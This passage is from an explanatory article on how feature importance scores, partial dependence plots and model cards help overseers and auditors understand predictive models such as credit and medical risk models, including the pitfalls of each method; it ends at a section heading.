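# Feature importance, partial dependence and model cards in the oversight of AI models

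## What global explanations and model cards tell an overseer

Feature importance scores, partial dependence plots and model cards summarize a predictive model for people who will not read its code. Most of these readers are overseers, meaning people who must approve, audit, supervise or contest a model that somebody else built. Importance scores rank the model's inputs by how much it relies on them. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one input changes. A model card is a short document in which the developer states what the model is for, how it did in tests and where it fails.

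Financial firms routinely use these summaries. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 81% of those using AI applied some method of explaining it. Feature importance was the most common, at 72%. These methods suit models that take a fixed list of named inputs, such as those that score credit or predict hospital readmissions. Generative AI, which takes free text, has since spread quickly. It made up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported to the same regulators this year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Classical machine learning is still slightly more widely adopted, at 75% compared with 71% for generative AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

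### From inputs to a decision

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. Each record also includes four facts from the day of the application, called features: the borrower's income, the number of recent missed payments, the share of available credit already in use, and the age of the oldest account. The outcome, default or repayment, is the target. In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) use the word "model" only for the function that turns features into a prediction of the target, not for the algorithm that finds it. The lender runs such an algorithm on 8,000 of the loans, the training data, and gets a model that takes the four features and returns an estimated probability of default. For an applicant with two missed payments and most of their credit in use, it might return 0.26.

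To turn that number into a decision, someone at the lender has to pick a threshold, say 0.20, and refuse everyone above it. Lenders using the same score set different thresholds. FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used credit scores in the United States, tells consumers that one lender may keep its lowest interest rates for people above 730 and another for people above 760.

The lender did not use the other 2,000 loans for training, so these held-out data give a fair test of the model. Suppose 200 of these borrowers defaulted. At a threshold of 0.20, the model would have refused 300 of the 2,000 borrowers, including 120 who defaulted. It would have refused 180 people who repaid and approved 80 who defaulted, for a total of 260 mistakes, or 13%. At a threshold of 0.30, it would have refused 150 borrowers, including 80 who defaulted. That gives 70 wrong refusals and 120 missed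 defaults, for a total of 190 mistakes, or 9.5%.

The second threshold looks better, but approving everybody would produce only 200 mistakes, or 10%, which also beats the model at its first setting. If a missed default costs the lender five times as much as a lost customer, however, the lower threshold is best, costing 580 units against 670 for the higher one and 1,000 for approving everybody. An overseer who sees only "13% error" therefore cannot tell whether the model is poor or its threshold reflects a sensible trade-off.

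Developers often use an error measure that needs no threshold. A common one squares the difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. For the applicant with a score of 0.26, the squared error is about 0.07 if they repay and about 0.55 if they default. The model's error is the average squared error over all held-out loans.

The choice of loans in that average matters a good deal. Wright and colleagues point out that an algorithm allowed to split its training data until every group holds a single case will predict those cases perfectly and can still fail on new ones. An error figure from training data is therefore almost no evidence for approving the model.

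### Reading a model and probing it

An overseer can read some models directly. A small decision tree is a set of nested rules, such as "if the applicant has missed more than two payments and has used more than 60% of their credit, the probability of default is 0.35." Anyone can follow a case down the branches and object to a rule. Wright and colleagues call such trees intuitive and easy to interpret, but add that they often predict rather poorly and can change greatly when the training sample changes.

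The usual remedy is to combine many trees. A random forest averages trees that each learned from a different random sample of the data, while gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by those before it. Combining trees improves prediction but makes the model unreadable. Each tree in a forest of 500 is still a list of plain rules, but the output is an average over all 500, which no reader can hold in mind. Gradient boosting was the most common model type in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, with 32% of reported uses. The practical way to study a model like this is to change the inputs, record the outputs and summarise the pattern. This is necessary even for someone who has the model file, since a person with every line of code may understand the model's behaviour no better than a person who can only run it.

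Probing can produce local or global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age adds two percentage points, blood pressure adds four, and current medication takes one away. A global explanation summarises behaviour over a whole set of cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as an account of how the model behaves "on average for a given dataset". The same credit model can therefore yield different global explanations for mortgage applicants and student card applicants, because the two groups differ.

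FICO publishes both global and local explanations of its credit scores. In the global explanation, payment history makes up about 35% of a score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and credit mix and new credit 10% each. The local explanation is a short list of "score factors" that consumers receive with each score, showing what most affected their own result, in order. The two need not agree. FICO warns that a new application can weigh more heavily on somebody with few accounts or a short history, so the general figure of 10% is a poor guide to its effect on that person's score. An applicant contesting a refusal needs the local explanation, while a regulator deciding whether lenders should use the score at all needs the global one.

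### Three questions and the tools that answer them

An overseer has three basic questions about a model's general behaviour: what it relies on, how its output responds to changes in its inputs, and what its makers built and tested it for. Feature importance addresses the first, partial dependence the second, and model cards the third. Producing each one requires different information or access.

| Question | Tool | What it takes to produce |
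|---|---|---|
| What does the model rely on? | Feature importance, for instance the rise in error after someone shuffles one feature's values among the cases | A model one can run, and cases with known outcomes |
| How does its output respond to an input? | Partial dependence plot | A model one can run, and cases, with or without outcomes |
| What did its makers build and test it for? | Model card | The developer's own knowledge of purpose, data and tests |

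The ranked bar chart in the first row is easy to read, but Padmanabhan and colleagues list what such a chart leaves out: whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk, at what value a feature begins to matter, and whether its effect depends on other features. If missed payments top the lender's ranking, the risk might rise gradually with each one or jump at the third. In either case, the lender could not defend a policy of refusing people after a single missed payment without checking the curve of predicted risk against missed payments.

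A sensible feature ranking also does not prove that the model works. Padmanabhan and colleagues compute importance for two heart-disease models without holding back any data for testing. The models broadly agree on the leading features, but the researchers caution that this agreement does not indicate how well either would predict for new patients.

No amount of probing can recover the developer's intentions either. Nothing in the lender's function records that it was trained on personal loans and never tried on small businesses, and it will still return a probability if given a bakery's figures. A model card should supply this missing information. FICO's guide for consumers is not a model card, but parts of it serve the same purpose. For example, it explains that a file needs at least one account open for six months and one reported within the past six months to receive a score. The guide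 gives much less detail on fairness. It asserts that independent research has shown the scores are not unfair to minorities, but gives no error rates for any group. An overseer should expect a model card to include those rates.

Readers also want different things from a model card. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that test scores that help a researcher or a customer may mean little to an investor or a policymaker. They discuss AI companies' disclosures in general, but the point applies to model cards too. A hospital buyer wants to know whether the tests included patients like the hospital's own, while a lawyer may care more about which uses the developer warned against.

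### Who asks, and what they can get hold of

Researchers on auditing classify access by what the developer makes available to an outsider. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) defines black-box access as letting an auditor only send the system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's inner workings, such as its numerical weights. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. *Access Denied* (2025) adds a grey-box level for auditors who can see only some of the inner workings.

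Bank validators, the staff who check a model independently of the team that built it, are usually the best placed when the bank built the model itself. Their position is much weaker with systems bought from third parties. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the regulators' latest survey that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, but only 24% did for third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. These answers are self-reported and, if anything, probably overstate how well firms understand their systems. Third-party systems make up 53% of those that firms rate as most consequential, up from 35% in 2024.

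A hospital that buys a risk model is generally in the same position as a bank that buys a model from a vendor. It gets documents, and perhaps a trial on its own patients' records if the contract allows one. External auditors get whatever access they can negotiate, and *Access Denied* quotes an earlier finding that getting sufficient access takes "extraordinary efforts".

Courts rely on the parties for information about a model. Eric Loomis appealed against a prison sentence in Wisconsin partly because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose vendor kept the weighting of its inputs secret. The state supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 and ordered that such scores come with written cautions. Later judges therefore received a description of the model's limits without access to the model itself.

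Journalists often have to work from outputs alone. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Its reporters could measure the program's errors, but they could not draw partial dependence curves because they could not run the program. Reporters occasionally get more access, as when the city of Rotterdam handed over the file of its welfare-fraud model.

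Researchers differ on how much access auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself, while documents only describe it, and because the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. That last claim holds only if the vendor lets auditors test the same version it deploys and the test cases resemble real ones. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, and want auditors to disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the minimum and the second concerns what a rigorous audit requires.

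Black-box access is enough in principle to compute importance scores and partial dependence plots. The obstacle is more often a lack of cases to run through the model, because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, even white-box access typically does not include the training data. An overseer who has only documents can check them for gaps and contradictions and can demand a rerun of the analysis, but has to take the charts on trust.

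### The model and the world

All of these charts describe the model, and no importance score or curve can show whether the world works the way the model does.

Suppose the lender's file has two columns for missed payments, one from its own books and one from a credit bureau, and the two always agree. One model learns to use only the lender's column and another only the bureau's, so they give every applicant the same probability. The importance ranking for the first model puts the lender's column at the top and the bureau's at zero, and the ranking for the second model reverses them. Each ranking is right about its own model, but a score of zero is not evidence that the records in that column have no bearing on who defaults.

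Researchers know this as the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, after the title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) distinguishes the two by their aims. Explaining the data means understanding the process that generated them, and explaining the model means understanding how it makes its predictions. A measure built to explain the data would give both columns full credit, since either is informative by itself. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticizes popular local methods because they can credit a feature that neither influences the output nor has any statistical link to one that does, which means the result is not true to the model or the data.

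An overseer usually needs to know how the model behaves, especially when the model is wrong about the world. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, in which a medical risk model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. The pattern in the records was real, but patients with asthma did better because doctors treated them aggressively. A chart showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk would describe this model accurately, but a reader who concluded that asthma protects people would be badly mistaken. A reader who dismissed the chart as an obvious error would also be mistaken, because a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would send home the patients who most needed care.

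Credit scores have the same problem in a milder form. FICO advises people against closing unused cards to raise their scores, because the score takes account of how old their accounts are. Keeping an unused card open may protect the score without making anyone better able to repay. Income is the opposite case, because it affects whether people can repay but plays no part in a FICO score. Any correct ranking of the score's inputs therefore gives it zero importance, and lenders ask applicants for it separately.

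## Ranking the inputs a model relies on

The most direct way to find out how much a model relies on a feature is to scramble that feature and see how much worse the predictions get. The result is the feature's permutation importance. For the lender's credit model and its 2,000 held-out loans, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Run the model on the held-out loans and compute its average error.
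2. Shuffle the column of missed payments, so that borrowers receive one another's figures at random. Leave the other columns and the record of who defaulted alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered loans, without retraining it, and compute the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Restore the column and do the same for the next feature.

Suppose the average squared error is 0.075 on the intact loans, 0.088 with missed payments shuffled and 0.078 with account age shuffled. The importance scores are the increases in error, 0.013 for missed payments and 0.003 for account age. Forecasting 10% for every borrower would give an error of 0.090, so with missed payments shuffled the model is only slightly more accurate than that constant forecast.

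In symbols, let f be the model, n the number of cases, xᵢ the features of case i, yᵢ its outcome, and L the error on a single case. Write xᵢ* for case i with a shuffled value of feature j. Then:

importance of feature j = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ*)) − (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Shuffling keeps the same values in the column, so just as many borrowers have two missed payments as before. It is meant to break the column's link with the outcome, but it also breaks the column's links with the other features, which causes most of the method's problems.

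*Random Forests*, a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, introduced permutation importance for forests of decision trees. For each tree, Breiman took the cases left out of its random sample, shuffled one feature's values among them and sent them down the tree. He then counted how many more mistakes the whole forest made. One test used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest trained on that issue alone got 4.3% of new cases wrong, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

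A second test, on diabetes records, gave less clear results. The top-ranked feature alone gave an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% for all features together. Adding the second-ranked feature lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the third-ranked feature lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to the second-ranked feature carrying some of the same information as the first. The features ranked highest in one model are therefore not necessarily the best set for building another.

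Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any predictive model under the name "model reliance". They divide the error after scrambling by the original error instead of subtracting, so a value of 1 means no reliance and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error. Missed payments in the lender's model would score 0.088/0.075, or 1.17. Values below 1 can occur if a model uses a feature the wrong way round, such as by treating missed payments as a good sign.

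Readers who compare two vendors' charts need to know whether each chart shows importance as a difference in error or as a ratio. If a rival model's error rises from 0.010 to 0.020 when someone shuffles the values for missed payments, its difference of 0.010 is smaller than the lender's 0.013, but its ratio of 2 is much larger than the lender's 1.17.

### Choices that change the scores

The analyst has to choose an error measure. Breiman counted misclassifications, but that count changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold. If shuffling moves a borrower's predicted risk from 0.26 to 0.21 and the lender refuses everyone above 0.20, the count stays the same, while the squared error changes. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial forest program, Breiman and a colleague later withdrew the misclassification count because it was too volatile with many features.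 They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the model gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. An overseer might reasonably ask for a ranking based on the lender's own costs, since that measures the harm the lender cares about.

Feature importance is also safer to compute on held-out data, because on the loans it was trained on, a model will appear to rely heavily on any feature whose noise it has memorised. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, therefore insist on cases the model has not seen. Fisher and colleagues, however, prove that training data can give good estimates if the sample is large enough and the family of candidate models is simple enough. Few overseers can check the second condition, so they have good reason to ask for a chart computed on training data to be redone on held-out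 data.

The result of a single shuffle also depends on luck, because the one borrower with twelve missed payments may swap values with a similar borrower or a very different one. The usual remedy is to shuffle many times and report the average and the spread. Fisher and colleagues remove the luck by pairing every borrower with every other borrower's value, which for 2,000 loans means 3,998,000 predictions per feature. Where that is too slow, they split the borrowers into two halves and swap values between the halves.

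Shuffling related features together instead of one by one changes the ranking more often than any other choice. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann trained a forest on house prices around Boston. Shuffling the strongest feature, the share of "lower status" residents, multiplied the error by about 4.3. Altmann then added an exact copy of that column and retrained the forest. Shuffling either the original or the copy now multiplied the error by about 2.4, and the number of rooms moved into first place. With a noisy copy, correlated at about 0.88 with the original, the multipliers were 3.3 and 1.2.

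Shuffling related columns together, so that each case receives a whole set of values from one other case, avoids this splitting. But someone must decide which features belong together, and that choice partly determines the ranking in advance, as when a developer groups ten columns as "payment behaviour" and leaves postcode on its own.

### Three other scores with the same name

Software packages also use the label "feature importance" for three quantities that involve no shuffling of held-out cases.

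Split gain, also known as impurity importance, applies only to tree models. Suppose a tree reaches a group of 100 loans with 10 defaults. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals twice the share of defaults times the share of repayments, here 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A split on missed payments produces one group of 80 loans with 2 defaults and another of 20 loans with 8. The weighted average impurity of the two groups is 0.135, so the split on missed payments has a gain of 0.18 − 0.135 = 0.045. The software adds up each feature's gains over every split in every tree. The total shows how much the trees used the feature to fit their training data, which can differ from how much it helps with new cases.

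Parr and colleagues showed the difference by training a forest to predict how much interest New York rental listings would attract, with a column of random numbers added to the real features. The random column ranked above the number of bedrooms and the number of bathrooms by split gain, but it ranked last by permutation importance, as it should. Split gain favours columns with many distinct values because they offer many places to split, and some of those splits will separate the training cases by chance. The number of bedrooms allows only a handful of splits. Split gain was the default in the main forest packages for both Python and R when Parr and colleagues wrote.

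SHAP values are calculated for one prediction at a time. The method, which takes its rule from game theory, adds the features of a case one by one in every possible order and credits each with the average change it causes in the prediction. To rank features globally, the software averages the absolute values of each feature's credits over all cases. This mean absolute SHAP value shows how far a feature typically moves the output. The calculation doesn't use actual outcomes, so a feature can rank high by changing predictions without making them more accurate. Such a feature would score near zero on permutation importance measured on held-out data.

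This average also carries the undeserved credits that *Regional Explanations* criticizes into the global ranking. The paper's example is a model that switches between two formulas depending on one feature. A lender might, for instance, score existing customers on their missed payments and newcomers on their income. An existing customer's income would still usually get some credit, because the SHAP calculation includes imaginary versions of that customer who are newcomers.

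To compute retraining importance, or leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the developer deletes a feature, trains a second model from scratch and records how much the error on held-out data rises. Parr and colleagues would make this the standard score if computing power were unlimited. Fisher and colleagues call it "algorithm reliance" and object that it compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. The objection seems right for an overseer, whose decision concerns the model in use rather than a retrained one. Retraining is the better guide to whether the lender could stop collecting a piece of personal information.

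| Score | Question it answers | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse would this model predict if this column were scrambled? | The model, and cases with outcomes |
| Split gain | How much did the trees use this feature to fit the training data? | The inside of a tree model |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | How far does this feature move the predictions, on average? | The model, and cases with or without outcomes |
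| Retraining importance | How much worse would a new model do without this feature? | The training data and the learning algorithm |

### What an average of SHAP values hides

Averaging can give a feature that has a large effect on a few people the same importance score as one that has a small effect on everyone. If a feature moves the predicted risk of 5% of applicants by 20 percentage points and does not affect the rest, its mean absolute SHAP value is one percentage point. A feature that moves every applicant's predicted risk by one point gets the same score. An overseer worried about unfair treatment of a minority would want to tell the two features apart.

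In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found that feature rankings depended on how SHAP values were summarized in a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value (0.73) but were among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values), because a few people had extreme losses.

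In a second model, which predicts the risk of death from health survey data, red and white blood cell counts both had a wide range of SHAP values. When the researchers ignored the top and bottom 5% of these values, only the white cell count still ranked highly. The red cell count's wide range probably came from a few unusual patients.

The same researchers interviewed ten developers with experience of such tools. All ten used averaged rankings somewhere in their work, though several knew the weaknesses, and one called ranking features "somewhat arbitrary". Seven of them then examined one of the two models, first with the usual chart and then with three more rankings beside it. Five looked for features whose position changed between charts and treated those as worth investigating. One participant, looking into blood pressure, found a group of patients with diastolic readings below 20, an unrealistic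 level that suggests missing or mistyped data.

The extra charts made participants less sure that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the single chart had made participants too confident. Participants also doubted that they would have time for four charts in ordinary work. The study cannot show how large these effects are, because it had only seven participants and they all saw the charts in the same order. The participants were also specialists, and a busy overseer would probably not be more suspicious of a single bar chart than they were.

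### Three models that agree on everyone

Even a carefully computed permutation score can be hard to interpret when features overlap. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are identical in every record and have a variance of 1. The outcome is their shared value plus some noise that nothing predicts. Three developers submit three models:

- Model A predicts x1.
- Model B predicts (x1 + x2)/2.
- Model C predicts 2·x1 − x2.

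For a person whose two values are both 3, all three predict 3. They agree on every real person, so no test on real records can distinguish them.

Each model has the form a·x1 + b·x2, where a and b add up to 1. Shuffling x1 replaces a person's value x with another person's value x′, which changes the prediction by a·(x′ − x). The two values come from unrelated people, so the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 = 2, and the average squared change is 2a². The noise in the outcome is unrelated to this change, so the average squared error also rises by 2a², which is the importance of x1. By the same argument, the importance of x2 is 2b².

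| Model | a, b | Shuffle x1 | Shuffle x2 | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B: (x1 + x2)/2 | ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C: 2·x1 − x2 | 2, −1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows why it helps to shuffle related features as a group. When both values come from one other person, they remain equal to each other, so the prediction changes by x′ − x in all three models. The group's importance is 2 in each model, which is consistent with the models behaving identically on real people.

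The other methods give different scores. Removing either x1 or x2 and retraining does not worsen predictions, because the new model can use the remaining feature instead, so both score zero. The usual form of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the others, scores each feature in proportion to its coefficient. In Model C, it would therefore score x1 twice as high as x2, whereas permutation importance scores x1 four times as high.

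Importances can also fall outside the range of these three models. Setting a to 10 and b to −9 produces another model with the same predictions but importances of 200 and 162. Fisher and colleagues address this ambiguity by reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all models in a chosen family that predict about equally well. In this example the range starts at zero, and its upper end depends on the family's limit on coefficients.

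### Shuffling forces the model to extrapolate

The single-feature scores in the table differ because shuffling creates combinations of values that never occur in the data. If someone has a value of 1 in both columns and the shuffle changes x1 to −1, Model A now predicts −1, Model B predicts 0 and Model C predicts −3. The importance scores come entirely from predictions like these, and the data offer no basis for preferring one to another because no record combines −1 and 1.

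*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues against permutation importance mainly because, when features depend on one another, shuffling sends many cases into regions with little or no training data. Predictions there depend on how the particular learning algorithm extrapolates. In the paper's example, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling makes the analyst evaluate it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) restates the argument.

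To test the argument, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which they knew how much each feature mattered. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the other four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The researchers trained forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and repeated the exercise 50 times. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

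A smaller simulation shows how a forest can assign importance to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. The outcome depended only on x1, but x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so the 200 training cases lay close to a diagonal line. In the empty corners, where one value is high and the other low, each tree predicts an average taken from cases at one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest's predictions there therefore change with x2. Shuffling x2 moves cases into these corners, which makes x2 appear important. Neural networks fail in a less regular way, as the predictions of networks trained on the same kind of data differ more the farther a case is from the real ones.

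*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, as long as the trained model stays the same, the permutation importance of an irrelevant but correlated feature does not shrink to zero however large the test set grows. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) formally states the missing condition, which is that shuffled cases must stay within the range of feature combinations that really occur. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test to detect scores that extrapolation has made unreliable.

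Extrapolation distorts importance scores more for some models than for others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted three models to a Boston housing data set. In a linear regression with interaction terms, the feature ZN, which records zoning for large plots, had a permutation importance of about 220. An error larger than the variance of the prices, which is about 84, is a sign of absurd predictions. When the researchers kept the shuffled values plausible, the score fell to 0.72 and ZN no longer ranked first. The random forest's scores hardly changed. A forest averages prices from its training data, so, unlike the regression, it cannot predict a price outside their range.

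SHAP values were also distorted. The same regression valued one house at $6,000, but the SHAP value for its property tax was $448,000. The software computed that figure using a prediction of about −$1 million for an imaginary version of the house.

### Alternatives that need another model

Hooker and Mentch recommend scores that keep the model close to real data. One is conditional permutation, which replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the person's other features. For example, it would give a borrower with a long, busy credit history a number of missed payments typical of such borrowers. The others require retraining the model without the feature, with a shuffled version of it, or with a plausible replacement.

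Each of these methods needs at least one more model, either to predict the outcome again or to predict the feature from the others. In the simulations, they all ranked the features in the same order and assigned less importance to the two correlated features as the correlation rose.

In a linear model, the ordinary permutation score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, as in the three-model example. The conditional score uses only the part of the variance that the other features cannot predict. The simulated features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, so a feature with a weight of 1 has an ordinary score of 2/12, or 0.167. With a correlation of 0.9, each feature of the pair predicts 81% of the other's variance, and the remaining 19% gives a conditional score of about 0.032. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the simulation and calculated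 0.033.

They call the conditional score the ground truth, while Hooker and Mentch took the weights as the correct ranking. The two correlated features have the same weight as the other three features of weight 1, but their conditional scores are only about a fifth as large. Both benchmarks are valid, since the weights measure a feature's effect with the others held fixed and the conditional score measures what the feature adds to the others. A claim that a method "recovers the true importance" therefore means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used.

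A feature's rank can depend on how its importance is measured. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model, presumably because other features, such as the month, carry much of the same information. An analyst selecting features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which the second ranking favoured.

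A weakness of conditional scores is that they require modelling how each feature depends on the rest, and the methods for doing this make assumptions. Borgonovo and colleagues, for instance, guarantee that their replacement values follow the real data only if the features' joint distribution has a particular bell-shaped structure. In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) use a more flexible method and show that, under squared error, the conditional score is twice the retraining score if both models predict as well as possible.

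Wang and colleagues give three possible explanations for a conditional importance score of zero in an individual case. The model may ignore the feature, the other features may completely determine the feature's value, or all its plausible values may lead to the same output. An overseer who wants to know whether a model uses applicants' sex needs to distinguish the first explanation from the second. If the inputs also include first names that nearly determine sex, the conditional score for sex can be near zero even when the model relies heavily on the sex column. Wang and colleagues also compute a joint score for groups of overlapping features, because two features can each look unimportant on their own but matter a great deal together.

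### What the original score still describes

A good defence of ordinary permutation importance is that it measures a feature's importance to the model itself. In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) show that in linear regression this shuffling score depends on the feature's coefficient and variance, not on its overlap with other features. The retraining score measures importance to the prediction task instead, and it shrinks almost linearly as the overlap grows. They do not argue that either score is better.

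Their account of forests also weakens the claim that correlated features score high purely because of an artefact. A tree picks one feature at a time to split on. If two nearly identical features each have a weight of 2, either one can stand in for both and acts like a single feature with a weight of 4, so the trees split on the pair early. Part of the high score therefore reflects the forest's real reliance on those features. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect, but their main simulation does not separate it from extrapolation. The effect also explains why a correlated pair gained importance in that simulation while Altmann's duplicated column lost it. Both features in the simulation contributed to the outcome, whereas the duplicate only shared the original column's signal.

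Whether this kind of reliance matters depends on what could go wrong when the model is used. Suppose x1 and x2 are the lender's two identical columns of missed payments, and the credit bureau, which supplies x1, sends a file with its rows out of order. This shuffles x1, and the impossible applicants that result are now real inputs. Model B's error rises by 0.5 and Model C's by 8. Retraining and conditional scores are zero for both columns in both models, so the lender could not tell from them that Model C is far riskier to use.

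## Plotting how the output changes with an input

A partial dependence plot shows the shape of a feature's effect on the output, which an importance ranking leaves out. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the plot alongside gradient boosting, to help interpret models that predict well but that nobody can read.

### Setting one input to the same value for everyone

To draw the curve for missed payments, an analyst takes these steps:

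1. Choose a grid of values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 missed payments.
2. Set missed payments to the first value for every borrower and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered records and average its outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining value on the grid.
5. Plot the averages against the values.

With f as the model, n as the number of cases and xᵢ as the features of case i, the height of the curve for feature j at a value v is:

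partial dependence at v = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

The procedure never uses the record of who defaulted. Suppose the lender runs it on four borrowers and the model returns these probabilities of default:

| Borrower | Real number of missed payments | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Set to 2 | Set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
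| Carla | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Dev | 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve. It rises by two percentage points for each of the first two missed payments and by fourteen for the third, so it gives little support to a policy of refusing people after one missed payment.

Averaging the model's outputs for the borrowers with their real payment records gives a steeper line, rising from 0.03 for the two with no missed payments to 0.08 for Carla and 0.40 for Dev. Part of that rise comes from the rest of Dev's file, since Dev's predicted risk would be 0.12 even with no missed payments. Partial dependence removes this difference by using the same four files at every point on the grid, but this means 12 of the 16 predictions in the table are for borrowers who do not exist.

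For a categorical feature, the plot is a set of bars, one for each category. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses the example of a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The analyst relabels every day in the data as summer, averages the predictions, and repeats this for the other three seasons.

### Reading the plot

The vertical range of the curve shows how far the feature moves the average output, here from 0.06 to 0.24, or 18 percentage points. Comparing two features requires checking their vertical axes, because many figures, including some of Friedman's, give each feature its own scale. A curve that fills its panel may cover a smaller range than one that looks nearly flat in the next panel.

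The units matter too. Some plots for yes-or-no outcomes show log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. One extra unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to 23% but a 50% risk to 73%.

Some software turns the spread of the curve into another "feature importance" score. For a numerical feature, the score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights, which is 0.082 for the four averages above. According to the textbook chapter, the score ignores interactions and weights each value of the feature equally, whether one person has it or thousands do. In the lender's example, the score is high mostly because of the point at three missed payments, and only Dev has missed that many.

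Good plots mark where the data lie, usually with small ticks along the horizontal axis or a histogram beneath it. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, for example, predicted rentals fall as the wind picks up but stop falling between 25 and 35 km/h. The ticks show that the data contain few such windy days, so the model probably had too little to learn from, and stronger wind may still deter cyclists even though the curve is flat.

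The shape of the curve is often what a specialist can judge best. Padmanabhan and colleagues plot the predicted risk of heart disease against ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise. The risk rises gently up to 2 mm and steeply from there to 3 mm, then levels off at about 0.7. A cardiologist can compare that shape with clinical experience, but the researchers caution that a plausible shape does not establish clinical validity.

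A flat curve can mean that the feature has no effect, or that it raises the output for half of the cases and lowers it for the other half, so that the effects cancel out in the average. Curves for individual cases, known as ICE curves, can tell these situations apart.

A plot of two features at once can also reveal such interactions. The analyst sets both features to each pair of values on a grid, averages the model's predictions for each pair, and draws the averages as a surface or heat map. Friedman did this for a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry. The prediction hardly changed with either gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, but it changed more with each as the other increased. Separate curves for the two features could not have shown this. Three features are too many to plot together on a page, so a developer has to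 choose which pairs to plot, and an overseer can reasonably ask how the developer chose them.

### Adding up small changes instead

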